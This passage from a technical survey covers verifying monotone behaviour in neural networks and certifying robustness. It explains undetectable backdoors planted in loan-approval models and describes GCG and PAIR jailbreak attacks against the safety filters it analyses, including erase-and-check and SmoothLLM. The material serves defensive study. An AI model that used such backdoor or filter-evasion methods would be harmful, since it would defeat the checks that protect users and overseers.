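*f*ᵘ(*x*) = max of *f*(*x*′) over all *x*′ ≤ *x*.

The corrected function is monotone because the set of inputs below *x* can only grow as *x* moves up. It predicted about as accurately as the original networks. The correction took a few seconds per prediction, because the solver had to search for only one input. Finding the worst reversal anywhere requires searching for two inputs, and took 48 minutes on a network with just three layers of 12 units.

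The correction makes outputs consistent, but it can spread mistakes. If a malware detector gives one harmless program too high a score, every program that contains it gets at least that score. Taking the minimum over all inputs above *x* is also monotone, but if one piece of malware has too low a score, everything it contains gets at most that score.

Sivaraman and colleagues also retrained their networks on the reversals the solver had found, which cut the number of test cases with a reversal by 62 percent on average. After the income network was retrained, the solver could find no reversals for the test cases when working hours changed. This doesn't prove that the network is monotone, because the solver searched only inputs comparable to those cases.

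### What later verifiers can handle

Newer tools rely on *bound propagation*, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use it to bound a network's slopes and prove monotonicity. If the lower bound on a slope is not negative, the proof is complete. If it is negative, the network may still be monotone, because the bound may be too loose. The tool can then split the inputs into smaller regions and try again. Developers compare general verification tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems.

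In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) used one of these tools, α,β-CROWN, on a 92,481-parameter network from an airborne wildfire detection system. For each of 2,011 pairs of an infrared background image and a fire pattern, they checked whether the network's confidence could drop below its starting value as the fire became up to twice as intense. The tool resolved every case within about five minutes on a single processor. For 56.4 percent of the pairs, it proved that confidence never fell below the starting value, and it found a counterexample for the rest.

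These proofs don't establish full monotonicity, because confidence could rise and then fall partway back without dropping below its starting value. The share of cases in which confidence never falls could therefore be lower than 56.4 percent. In a counterexample, confidence drops but may still be high enough to trigger an alarm. Each proof covers only one fire pattern against one background.

The researchers could check so large a network partly because each question varied only one number, the fire's intensity. They also asked whether the network would still detect a fire when four numbers varied, covering the fire's intensity, its exact position and the blur of the sensor. With a graphics processor and a four-hour limit per question, the tool ran out of time on 1,251 of these 2,011 questions. The small language model with monotone feed-forward layers has about 650 times as many parameters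 as the wildfire detector, and there is no agreed order on its inputs.

### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that checking monotonicity is *co-NP-complete* for ReLU networks, and credits his own 2025 paper with the earlier proof. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For monotonicity, that proof is a single reversal, which anyone can confirm by running the network twice. Nobody knows of a similarly short proof that works for every monotone network. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in co-NP. That would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

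The proof shows that a monotonicity checker could solve logic puzzles. Take a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and ask whether any assignment satisfies them all, a standard hard problem. Wurm builds a ReLU network *g*(*z*) that is zero everywhere if no assignment works and reaches 1 if one does. He then adds an input *t* between 0 and 1 and defines

*M*(*z*, *t*) = max(0, *g*(*z*) − *t*).

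If no assignment works, *M* is always zero and therefore monotone. If some assignment works, then *g*(*z*) = 1 for some *z*, and raising *t* from 0 to 1 at that *z* lowers the output from 1 to 0. Deciding whether *M* is monotone in *t* therefore also decides whether a working assignment exists.

Monotonicity is exactly as hard to check as an interval property, which says that the output stays within a given range for every input in a given region. Robustness verification tools already check properties of this kind, so Wurm concludes that the same solvers can check monotonicity once an engineer puts the problem in a suitable form. For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, the problem is at least as hard and probably harder.

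Worst-case hardness means that, unless P = NP, no tool can quickly give a correct answer for every network, though a particular network may not be hard to check, as the wildfire results show. Some checks will run out of time, and an evaluator can't count those as passes. Not all hard cases are finely tuned constructions. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Mojtaba Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, exact verification of ReLU networks stays hard on average even after random noise is added to every weight. The networks in that result start from worst-case examples, so it doesn't show that networks trained on real data are hard to check.

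A designer can avoid the search by restricting the signs of the weights. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) takes this approach, and two runs of the network are then enough to bound its output over a range of inputs.

### Testing with queries alone

Outside evaluators often can't see a network's weights. *Property testing*, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how much they can learn from a few queries, each of which reveals the output for one input. A function is *ε-far* from monotone if at least a fraction ε of its outputs would have to change to make it monotone. With probability at least two-thirds in each case, a *tester* must accept a function that is monotone and reject one that is ε-far from monotone. It may give either answer for a function that is neither. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer makes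 errors rarer.

The classic setting is a pass-or-fail function of *n* yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a program requests each of *n* permissions. There are 2ⁿ possible cases, but a tester that Khot, Minzer and Safra published in 2018 needs only about √*n* queries for a fixed ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

*Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that no tester can do much better. For any constant *c* > 0, there is an ε for which every tester needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as *n*^{1/2 − *c*}, even if it chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The best previous lower bound grew roughly as the cube root of *n*.

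Their proof extends older constructions that divide the possible cases into very many regions and give each region a secret input. Within a region, the output either equals the secret input, which is consistent with monotonicity, or is its opposite. A tester can only tell which by comparing two cases from the same region that differ in the secret input. Changing only a few inputs will probably miss the secret one, while changing many usually leads out of the region. A known shortcut let testers avoid this difficulty in the older constructions, and Chen and colleagues block it by nesting regions inside regions over many levels.

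A safety test suite is usually a list of cases, some of which are comparable, and seldom contains every combination of *n* features. *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (Yoshida, 2026) studies this more general setting. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Here the points are cases, and each arrow leads from a case to a harder one. *n* is now the number of cases instead of features, and the outputs can be any numbers, such as failure rates.

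A classic tester for such orders uses about √(*n*/ε) queries. To see where this number comes from, suppose that ε*n* separate pairs of cases are reversed and the evaluator tests *k* cases at random. The chance of testing both members of a given pair is about (*k*/*n*)², so the expected number of reversals found is about

ε*n* × (*k*/*n*)² = ε*k*²/*n*,

which reaches 1 when *k* is √(*n*/ε). For 10,000 cases and an ε of 1 percent, that is 1,000 queries, up to a constant factor.

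Yoshida's new testers need fewer queries when the order has few direct links, meaning arrows that don't skip over a case in between. With *m* direct links, one of them uses about *m*^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) queries. If the 10,000 cases have 20,000 direct links, that is about 585 queries, again up to a constant factor. Yoshida also proves that, for some orders, testers that choose all their queries in advance can't do much better than these. The proof relies on outputs that can take many values, and the known lower bound for pass-or-fail results is far weaker, so tests that need far fewer queries may exist for those results.

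All these results assume that a query returns the exact output, whereas an evaluator can only estimate a chatbot's failure rate from repeated runs.

### One rare exception

If a tester accepts a function, that is evidence that only a few of the function's outputs would have to change to make it monotone. But one of those few can be the failure that matters most, as with level 137 in the binary search example.

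Suppose each test case combines up to 20 features, each of which makes it harder, for a total of 1,048,576 possible cases. A network passes all of them except the easiest, which has none of the features. Every other case is harder than the failed one, so there are 1,048,575 reversals. But changing that one output would make the function monotone, so it differs from a monotone function on fewer than one in a million cases. All the reversals involve the failed case, so an evaluator who doesn't test it sees none of them. A random sample of 10,000 cases would include it about 1 percent of the time.

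Most evaluators would try the easiest case anyway, but the failure could be at one of the 1,140 cases with exactly three features, and 131,071 harder cases would still pass. Queries alone can't rule this out unless they cover every case that has a harder one above it, because a network that fails only at an untested case gives the same answers on every tested case as a network that never fails. The definition of ε-far also gives every case equal weight, whereas users may send some kinds of request far more often than others, and attackers look for the exceptions. Random sampling can still put a statistical upper bound on how common reversals are in tests of language models.

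A solver with access to the weights searches rare inputs as thoroughly as common ones. It is limited by computing time, and someone who wants to hide a failure can exploit that limit.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows a secret change a network's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The company can add a backdoor based on digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. A customer who buys the secret can make tiny changes to an application, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount, so that it contains a valid signature. The network detects the signature and approves the loan. It handles all other applications as it would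 without the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can be done to any model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ, however they choose their queries.

Suppose the original network is monotone, so that a higher income never hurts an applicant. In the altered network, an applicant with a low income and a valid signature gets the loan, but someone with a higher income and otherwise identical details doesn't, because changing the income invalidates the signature. These two applicants form a reversal. Since the original network has no reversals, every reversal in the altered network includes at least one input on which the two networks differ. Finding a reversal through queries is therefore as hard as finding the backdoor.

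Access to the weights does not always help. For two simple training methods that use randomly chosen features, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with the weights and the training data. The saboteur follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. They point out that such a backdoor is also an obstacle to certifying robustness, and similar reasoning applies to monotonicity. A fast check that passed the normally trained networks and failed the sabotaged ones would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. The theorem concerns deliberate sabotage of particular kinds of model, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such hidden failures.

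A reversal can't be hidden in a network built to be monotone with non-negative weights, because anyone who has the weights can check their signs. For other networks, Goldwasser and colleagues consider defenses that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The customer could demand proof that the company ran the training correctly, including its choice of random numbers, but this is hard to arrange when the company also supplies the expertise. The customer could train the network a little further, but the signature backdoor can be built to survive that. The customer could also add random noise to each input before running the network on it, which can disrupt the backdoor if the customer knows a limit on how much the attacker changes the input.

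## Certified robustness and the size of a perturbation

Adding random noise to an input can disrupt a backdoor, and it can also help certify a classifier's result. In *randomized smoothing*, a system runs a classifier on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. A large enough majority proves that no small change to the input would alter the result. The method doesn't need the network's weights, so it works on networks far too large for a solver. It orders inputs by the size of the attacker's change, which an evaluator can measure before running any test.

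### What a certified radius covers

A certificate at radius *r* proves that a classifier gives the same output for every input within distance *r* of a given input *x*. The certificate is monotone because inputs within any smaller distance of *x* are also within *r*, so the same proof covers them.

A classifier's behavior at single points need not be monotone in distance. For example, a classifier whose input is one number *z* might behave safely when *z* is less than 1 away from zero, unsafely from 1 to 2, and safely again beyond 2. Starting from *x* = 0, it passes at distance 0.5, but it fails at 1.5 and passes at 3, which is a reversal. A certificate at radius 3 would be false because it would also have to cover 1.5. No valid certificate can reach a radius of 1, where the unsafe behavior begins.

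### Randomized smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) take any base classifier, add Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ to every number in its input, and return the output that the classifier gives most often. They work out the largest radius around an input within which this majority vote is guaranteed not to change.

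Suppose the base classifier has two possible outputs, safe and unsafe, and gives the safe one on at least a share *p* of the noisy copies of *x*, with *p* above one half. An attacker changes *x* by δ, whose length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in *x*. The certificate has to bound how far the share of safe outputs can fall.

The noisy copies of *x* + δ have the same bell-shaped distribution as those of *x*, shifted by δ. The safe share falls most if the base classifier is safe on exactly the points that the shift makes relatively rarer, which are those farthest back along the direction of δ. The worst case is therefore a flat boundary perpendicular to δ that separates safe points from unsafe ones. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other arrangement with the same *p* is worse.

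Let Φ(*t*) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For a share *p* of the noisy copies of *x* to be on the safe side, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from *x*. The attacker's change brings the input closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the safe share becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half as long as the expression in parentheses is positive. The certified radius is therefore

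*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28 and *R* is about 0.64. A change of length 0.3 could lower the safe share from 90 percent to 75 percent, and one of length 0.64 could lower it to 50 percent. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.64 can alter one pixel value by about 163 of the usual 255 steps, or 1,000 pixel values by about five steps each.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. Smoothing the one-number classifier with σ = 0.5 gives a safe share of 95.5 percent at zero and a certified radius of 0.85. The smoothed classifier stays safe until about 1.03, so the certificate slightly understates the safe range. The guarantee also doesn't make behavior monotone, since the smoothed classifier is unsafe at 1.5 but safe again at 3.

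Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large neural network, so the system estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound. The certificate then holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 percent. The sample size also limits the radius. If all 1,000 noisy copies in a sample are safe, the bound on *p* at that confidence is 0.993, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.23. If the sample has 100,000 copies and all are safe, the radius rises only to 1.91.

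More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 67 percent accuracy with σ = 0.25 and could certify a correct answer at radius 0.5 for 49 percent of images. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44 percent, and they could certify a correct answer at radius 3 for 12 percent of images.

Methods developed after those 2019 results strengthen the certificates by removing the noise from each copy before classifying it. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to LLaVA-Guard, a model that judges whether an image and a text together violate a safety policy. When an attacker could change only the image, the average certified radius was 3.99.

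This figure isn't comparable with the ImageNet ones, because the smoothed filter doesn't use a majority vote. It flags an input if more than 0.0046 percent of the noisy copies look unsafe, or about one in 22,000. With a threshold of τ instead of one half, the radius becomes

*R* = σ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

If σ is 1 and half of the noisy copies look unsafe, the radius is zero under a majority vote and 3.91 under this threshold. The low threshold makes an unsafe input harder to disguise, but it also makes the filter more likely to flag harmless inputs. The average also leaves out inputs that none of the compared methods could certify. A certified radius is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold, the accuracy and the share of inputs it applies to.

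### Certificates and failed attacks

A certificate at radius 0.64 proves that the nearest failure is at least that far away, and a successful attack at distance 2 proves that it is no farther than 2. A failed attack establishes neither kind of bound. Someone who attacks the one-number classifier only at distance 3 will find no failure, although the classifier fails at distance 1. Similarly, random changes to an image may cause no error at a large radius even though a search guided by the network's gradient finds one at a small radius. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defenses that had seemed robust.

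A missing certificate isn't evidence of a failure either. Most methods that work on large networks are conservative, so they sometimes don't certify a radius even though no failure lies within it. For example, smoothing can't certify the one-number classifier at radius 0.9, although the smoothed version is safe there.

Nesting provides a standard check on attacks. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't succeed less often when the limit rises. If the measured success rate falls as the limit rises, the search is missing attacks, and the evaluator should fix the search before trusting the results. One fix is to start each search from the best attack found under the smaller limit. With no limit, success should approach 100 percent, since the attacker can replace the whole image.

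Passing the first part of this check doesn't show that an attack is strong. An attack that never works also passes, because its success rate is zero at every limit and so never falls. A gradient-based attack could fail this way if the defense leaves it almost no gradient to follow, as may have happened with the partly monotone T5 model.

Delattre and colleagues attacked their own smoothed filter on 20 examples, starting at the largest changes they had certified. The attack made 74.3 percent of noisy copies look safe, and it needed 99.995 percent to get past the filter. The share rose to 75.3 percent when the image change could be 1.5 times as large, and to 76.6 percent when it could be three times as large. With the original image limit and four extra text tokens, the share was 90.2 percent. It never fell as the limits rose, although the differences between the first three results are well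 within the margin of error. The paper also describes these percentages as the share of attacks that crossed the threshold, but that would contradict its certificate, because 74.3 percent of attacks would then have succeeded within the certified limits.

### Erase-and-check

A certificate for text usually covers attacks that add, delete or replace up to a set number of tokens. In the simplest case, the attacker adds tokens to a harmful prompt. Automated attacks such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) search for a string to add, often gibberish, that makes a chatbot comply.

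*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defense against added tokens. The method runs a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt harmful or safe, on the whole prompt and on versions with up to *d* tokens erased. It flags the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

Suppose an attacker appends a string α of at most *d* tokens to a harmful prompt *P* that the filter flags. The system erases one token from the end of *P* + α, then two, and so on up to *d*. Once it has erased as many tokens as α contains, only *P* is left. The filter flags *P*, so the system flags *P* + α. This proof holds for every such α, including strings that no current attack would find.

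The guarantee therefore covers exactly those harmful prompts that the filter catches without an attack. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Llama 2, a general language model, caught 92 percent of 520 prompts, and DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, caught all 120 in its test set. These detection rates are also the certified rates, whichever tokens the attacker adds. When no tokens were erased, a GCG attack cut DistilBERT's detection rate to zero with only 12 added tokens.

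The number of versions the system must check depends on where the attacker can put the tokens. The table shows this number for a 20-token prompt when the system erases up to six tokens. It also shows the chance of flagging a harmless prompt if each check has a 0.5 percent false-alarm rate and the checks are independent.

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Versions to check | Chance of a false alarm |
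|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 3.4% |
| In one block anywhere | 106 | 41% |
| Anywhere, separately | 60,460 | almost 100% |

Protection against longer strings at the end also costs more. To cover 20 added tokens, the system runs 21 checks, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.995²¹ ≈ 10 percent.

Real checks are not independent, because the filter sees many similar versions of the same prompt, so the actual false alarm rate can be much lower. When erasing up to 20 tokens from the end, Kumar and colleagues measured false alarms on about 3 percent of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 2 percent with DistilBERT, which they had trained to recognize shortened harmless prompts as harmless. When DistilBERT checked every way of erasing up to six tokens, it flagged only 0.8 percent of harmless prompts but took 28 seconds per prompt.

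Some false alarms are unavoidable, as with monotone malware detectors. A system that can erase tokens anywhere must flag "Don't tell me how to make the poison" if its filter flags the request without "Don't."

Kumar and colleagues also built faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts. One checks a random 30 percent of them and still caught more than 90 percent of prompts with GCG strings of up to 20 tokens. These versions have no guarantee. The researchers designed the strings to fool only the filter, so an attack aimed at the whole system might evade detection more often.

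### Voting on shortened texts

Randomized smoothing also works for text if the system deletes tokens at random instead of adding noise. Suppose it deletes each token with probability *q*, classifies what is left, and repeats this many times before taking a vote between two outputs. An attacker replaces *r* tokens. With probability *q*ʳ, the system deletes all of the replaced tokens, and what is left is the same as if the attacker had done nothing. The winning output's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − *q*ʳ. If that share was *p* before the attack, the result can't change as long as

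*p* − (1 − *q*ʳ) > ½.

With *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.95, five replaced tokens leave at least 54 percent of the vote, while six could leave only 48 percent, so the certified radius is five tokens. If the system deletes only half of the tokens, a single replacement could reduce the share to 45 percent, so the system cannot certify robustness to any replacements.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of argument to any mixture of added, deleted and replaced tokens. The *edit distance* between two texts is the smallest number of such changes that turns one into the other. Earlier methods deleted the same share of every text, but a long text can usually lose a larger share and remain classifiable. AdaptDel therefore uses a higher deletion rate for longer texts, which requires a new proof because adding a token also changes the rate.

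Huang and colleagues tested it on restaurant and film reviews, spam, and unreliable news. The average certified radius rose by more than 50 percent compared with earlier methods, and accuracy fell by at most 2 percent. They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that corresponds to only four or five more edits, because there are ten million ways to replace one token.

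The text certificates of Delattre and colleagues are similarly small. They certified an average of 3.26 tokens against an attacker who could only add tokens at the end, and 1.02 against one who could change any token. They explain that changing one or two tokens of an unsafe prompt is often enough to switch the model's decision.

Attackers can also change text and image together. Separate certificates for each don't rule out such an attack, because the two changes can reinforce each other and succeed even when both stay within their limits. Delattre and colleagues therefore certify pairs of limits. In their tests, the image and the text were each harmless alone and unsafe only in combination. The average certified image radius was 3.76 with one added token allowed. When tokens could be changed arbitrarily, the average text limit fell to 0.33 tokens, so for many inputs they could not certify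 even one changed token.

These pairs of limits are only partially ordered, so the system needs a frontier of certificates instead of a single number. Computing the frontier took about 500 seconds per input, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

The guarantees for AdaptDel and this joint method don't depend on how attackers choose their changes, but they hold only with the stated confidence because the system estimates the vote from a sample. Erase-and-check's guarantee doesn't need a confidence level if its filter always gives the same answer to the same prompt, as DistilBERT does.

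### Guarantees that depend on estimates

SmoothLLM, an earlier defense against jailbreaks, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, sends each copy to the chatbot, and follows the majority of the responses. Its original guarantee assumed that a jailbreak always fails when at least *k* characters of the attacker's added string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. As more characters changed, the attack success rate fell quickly and then leveled off above zero.

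They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that after at least *k* changes the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. For one kind of GCG test on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292*e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013.

For ε = 0.05, this gives *k* = 6. The example is a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string, in which SmoothLLM changes 24 characters. About 98 percent of the time, at least six of those changes fall in the attack string. The attack therefore fails on each copy with probability at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93 percent. With a vote over ten copies, the calculated chance of stopping the attack is above 99.99 percent.

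Here *k* counts the characters the defense changes, so it is not a certified radius and doesn't limit the size of the attack. The guarantee also depends on how accurate the estimate of ε is, and that estimate comes from attacks the researchers tried. An average over attacks can mislead. Suppose 5 percent of attack strings survive any random changes and the rest never do. The average success rate is 5 percent, as in the example, but the vote stops only 95 percent of attacks, however many copies the system uses. An attacker who can try many strings would eventually find one that survives.

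The estimate also depends on the kind of attack. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a harmful request until a chatbot complies. Under random character changes, its success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and leveled off at a higher value. If that value is above ε, no choice of *k* satisfies the assumption.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a property of the model's responses. It picks out the most important words of a text, repeatedly replaces a random selection of them with synonyms, discards versions whose meaning seems to have drifted, and takes a vote over the model's responses to the rest. The paper reports average certified radii for ChatGPT-3.5 of 1.58 words on short film reviews, 3.51 on news articles and 1.16 on math problems. An earlier method that masked words scored 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

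Wang and colleagues' proof includes a factor γ for how often the model's answer changes when a word the attacker altered remains in the text. The safe choice is 1, the worst case, but they use the winning answer's share of the vote, which is valid only if the answer is independent of whether such a word remains. The proof also requires the filled-in words to depend only on the words the system keeps, but CluCERT fills the gaps with synonyms of the words it removes, which the attacker may have altered. Finally, the radius applies to the shortened text, but changing the original could change which words the system selects as important. The reported radii are therefore estimates of robustness, not strict guarantees.

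### A certificate with an error in its proof

The largest radii reported for text come from Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their system hides randomly chosen tokens in a prompt from the model, repeats this many times and takes a vote on whether to refuse. They also fine-tune the model to recognize harmful requests from incomplete prompts. They report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against the GCG attack when the system keeps 70 percent of the tokens.

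Such a radius is impossible because a model could refuse every harmful prompt except those containing one particular trigger token. The original prompt lacks the trigger, so the model refuses every shortened version of it and the vote is unanimous. If an attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70 percent of the shortened versions keep it, so the model complies in 70 percent of the votes. The vote counts on the original prompt can't rule out such a model, so they can't certify robustness to even one replaced token.

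The theorem states the wrong condition for a certificate. Let ρ be the probability that the system hides every token the attacker changed. The theorem requires the winning output to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof shows that the lead must be more than 2 − 2ρ. With 70 percent of tokens kept and one token changed, ρ is 0.3 and the required lead is 1.4, but no lead can exceed 1. Even the theorem's weaker condition would allow a certificate for at most seven changed tokens with the 100,000 samples per prompt that Cheng and colleagues used.

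The attack results don't depend on the proof. GCG succeeded 84.2 percent of the time against the original Llama 3 model and 1.2 percent of the time against the defended one. Accuracy on harmless questions fell only from 96.5 to 94.1 percent. The defense may well be good, but the evidence for it is that attacks failed.

### Why rewording escapes

The requests "How do I pick a lock?" and "What's the trick to opening a door without its key?" ask for nearly the same thing but share almost no words. Erasing tokens from the second never produces the first, so erase-and-check gives no guarantee connecting them. The edit distance between them is also far larger than the few tokens that the valid certificates above cover. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only "a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

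A larger radius would not solve the problem. Replacing all ten tokens of a ten-token prompt can produce any other prompt of that length, so a filter certified against ten replacements would have to give every ten-token prompt the same answer. A useful filter has to let harmless prompts through, so the certified radius around a harmful prompt must be smaller than the distance to the nearest harmless prompt that the filter allows.

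Adding "Don't" to a request for a poison recipe makes it harmless with one edit, while rewording the request may take ten edits and leave it harmful. Any edit-distance radius that includes the reworded request would then also include the harmless one. A distance based on meaning could place the reworded request closer to the original, but measuring it would probably take another neural network, and attackers could look for wordings that this network misjudges.

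## Physical control systems that preserve order

Unlike requests, many physical quantities, such as the traffic on a road or the water in a tank, have an agreed order. In some physical systems, a larger state now never leads to a smaller state later, so a test of the largest state covers every smaller one.

A *dynamical system* has a state *x*, such as the density of traffic on each road, and an outside input *u*, such as the rate at which cars arrive. A rule *f* gives the next state, *f*(*x*, *u*). The system is monotone if

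*x* ≤ *y* and *u* ≤ *v* imply *f*(*x*, *u*) ≤ *f*(*y*, *v*).

Biologists had long used monotone systems without inputs, and Angeli and Sontag's *Monotone Control Systems* extended the definition to systems with inputs. The paper also gives a test for systems described by differential equations. Such a system is monotone if raising one variable never slows the growth of another, and raising an input never slows the growth of any variable. In a system that updates in discrete steps, raising a variable must also never lower that variable's next value.

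### Two roads

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use a small traffic model with two roads in a row. The densities *q*₁ and *q*₂ run from 0 to 50, and the system is unsafe if either exceeds 40. A road with density *q* tries to send on *D*(*q*) = 10(1 − *e*^(−0.1*q*)) cars and has room for *S*(*q*) = 10(1 − (*q*/50)³). The flow *F* from the first road to the second is the smaller of *D*(*q*₁) and *S*(*q*₂). With an inflow of *u*, the next densities are

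*q*₁ + ½(*u* − *F*) and *q*₂ + ½(*F* − *D*(*q*₂)).

When there is more traffic on the first road, more flows onto the second. A fuller second road lets less in, so more stays on the first. Extra traffic on a road never clears completely in one step, so the model is monotone.

Suppose both roads start with a density of at most 10 and the inflow can vary but never exceeds 8.3. The heaviest case starts at (10, 10) with a constant inflow of 8.3. The densities go to (11.0, 10.0), then (11.8, 10.2), and level off near 17.7 on both roads. No lighter start or inflow can produce higher densities at any step.

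The proof works for any monotone system. Let *X*ₜ be the state at step *t* from the largest start under the largest input *U*, and let *x*ₜ be the state in some other run. At the start, *x*₀ ≤ *X*₀. If *x*ₜ ≤ *X*ₜ at some step, then at the next step

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ) ≤ *f*(*X*ₜ, *U*) = *X*ₜ₊₁,

so the order holds at every step. Now suppose the set of unsafe states is upward-closed, as it is when unsafe means that some density exceeds a limit. If *x*ₜ were unsafe, *X*ₜ would be unsafe too. A safe run in the heaviest case therefore proves that every lighter run is safe.

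If a quantity must stay between two limits, the evaluator needs a second run, from the smallest starting state under the smallest input, to check the lower limit. The argument doesn't work for an unsafe region in the middle of the range, because the run from the largest starting state under the largest input could pass above that region while a run with smaller values goes through it.

### Certificates that hold forever

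A simulation covers only as many steps as someone runs. To prove safety for all time, engineers use a barrier certificate, a function *B* with thresholds γ ≤ δ < η that satisfies three conditions:

- *B*(*x*) ≤ γ at every starting state.
- *B*(*x*) ≥ η at every unsafe state.
- If *B*(*x*) ≤ δ, then *B*(*f*(*x*, *u*)) ≤ δ for every possible input.

The system starts below δ and can never cross it, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

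For the two roads, let *B* be the higher of the two densities and let δ be 25. Starting states have *B* ≤ 10 and unsafe states have *B* above 40. The third condition covers every state with both densities at most 25, but because the model is monotone, it is enough to check (25, 25). From there, with an inflow of 8.3, the next state is about (24.8, 24.8). Every state with lower densities leads to densities no higher than these, so one simulated step proves that the densities never exceed 25.

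Alavi and colleagues prove that if a monotone system with an upward-closed unsafe set is safe, it has a barrier certificate that is itself monotone. Their certificate *B* has a low value on the set of all reachable states and all states below them, and a high value everywhere else. This set can't contain an unsafe state, because some reachable state above it would then be unsafe too. The system also can't leave the set, because a state below a reachable one moves to a state below another reachable one. The construction requires knowing which states are reachable, so it proves that a certificate exists without giving a practical way to find it.

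To search for one, they divide the states into boxes and check only corners. *B* is low enough throughout a box of starting states if it is low enough at the highest corner, and high enough throughout an unsafe box if it is high enough at the lowest corner. For the third condition, they take every box where *B* is at most δ at the lowest corner and check that *B* is at most δ after one step from the highest corner under the highest input.

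These checks can fail for a safe system if the boxes are too large. Alavi and colleagues first covered all the safe states of the two-road model with one box. From its highest corner, (40, 40), the next state is about (41.7, 37.5), which is unsafe. The jam then clears, and both densities fall back below 25 within 100 steps. Alavi and colleagues therefore used a multi-step certificate, which requires that if *B* has been at most δ for *K* steps in a row, it is still at most δ at the next step. With *K* = 100, four boxes were enough, and the computation took 0.05 seconds.

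With *K* = 1, their program had to split the states into 103,000 boxes, more because it chose the boxes at random points than because the problem is difficult. A handful of boxes would be enough if one of them had its highest corner at (25, 25).

### Learning certificates for large systems

A neural network can learn a certificate when nobody can guess one. Alavi and colleagues use a *max-monotone network*, which combines the largest state variable with maximums of weighted sums of the variables. It passes each of these through a small network with non-negative weights and outputs the minimum of the results. They prove that this design can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes.

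Training penalizes every failed corner check. If the total penalty reaches exactly zero, all the checks pass and the network is a valid certificate. Otherwise, the result doesn't show whether the system is safe. The program needs only a simulator that returns the next state for any chosen state and input.

| System | State variables | Steps ahead (*K*) | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
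| Animal populations | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Ribosomes moving along RNA | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 7 minutes |
| Oscillators, power-grid layout | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

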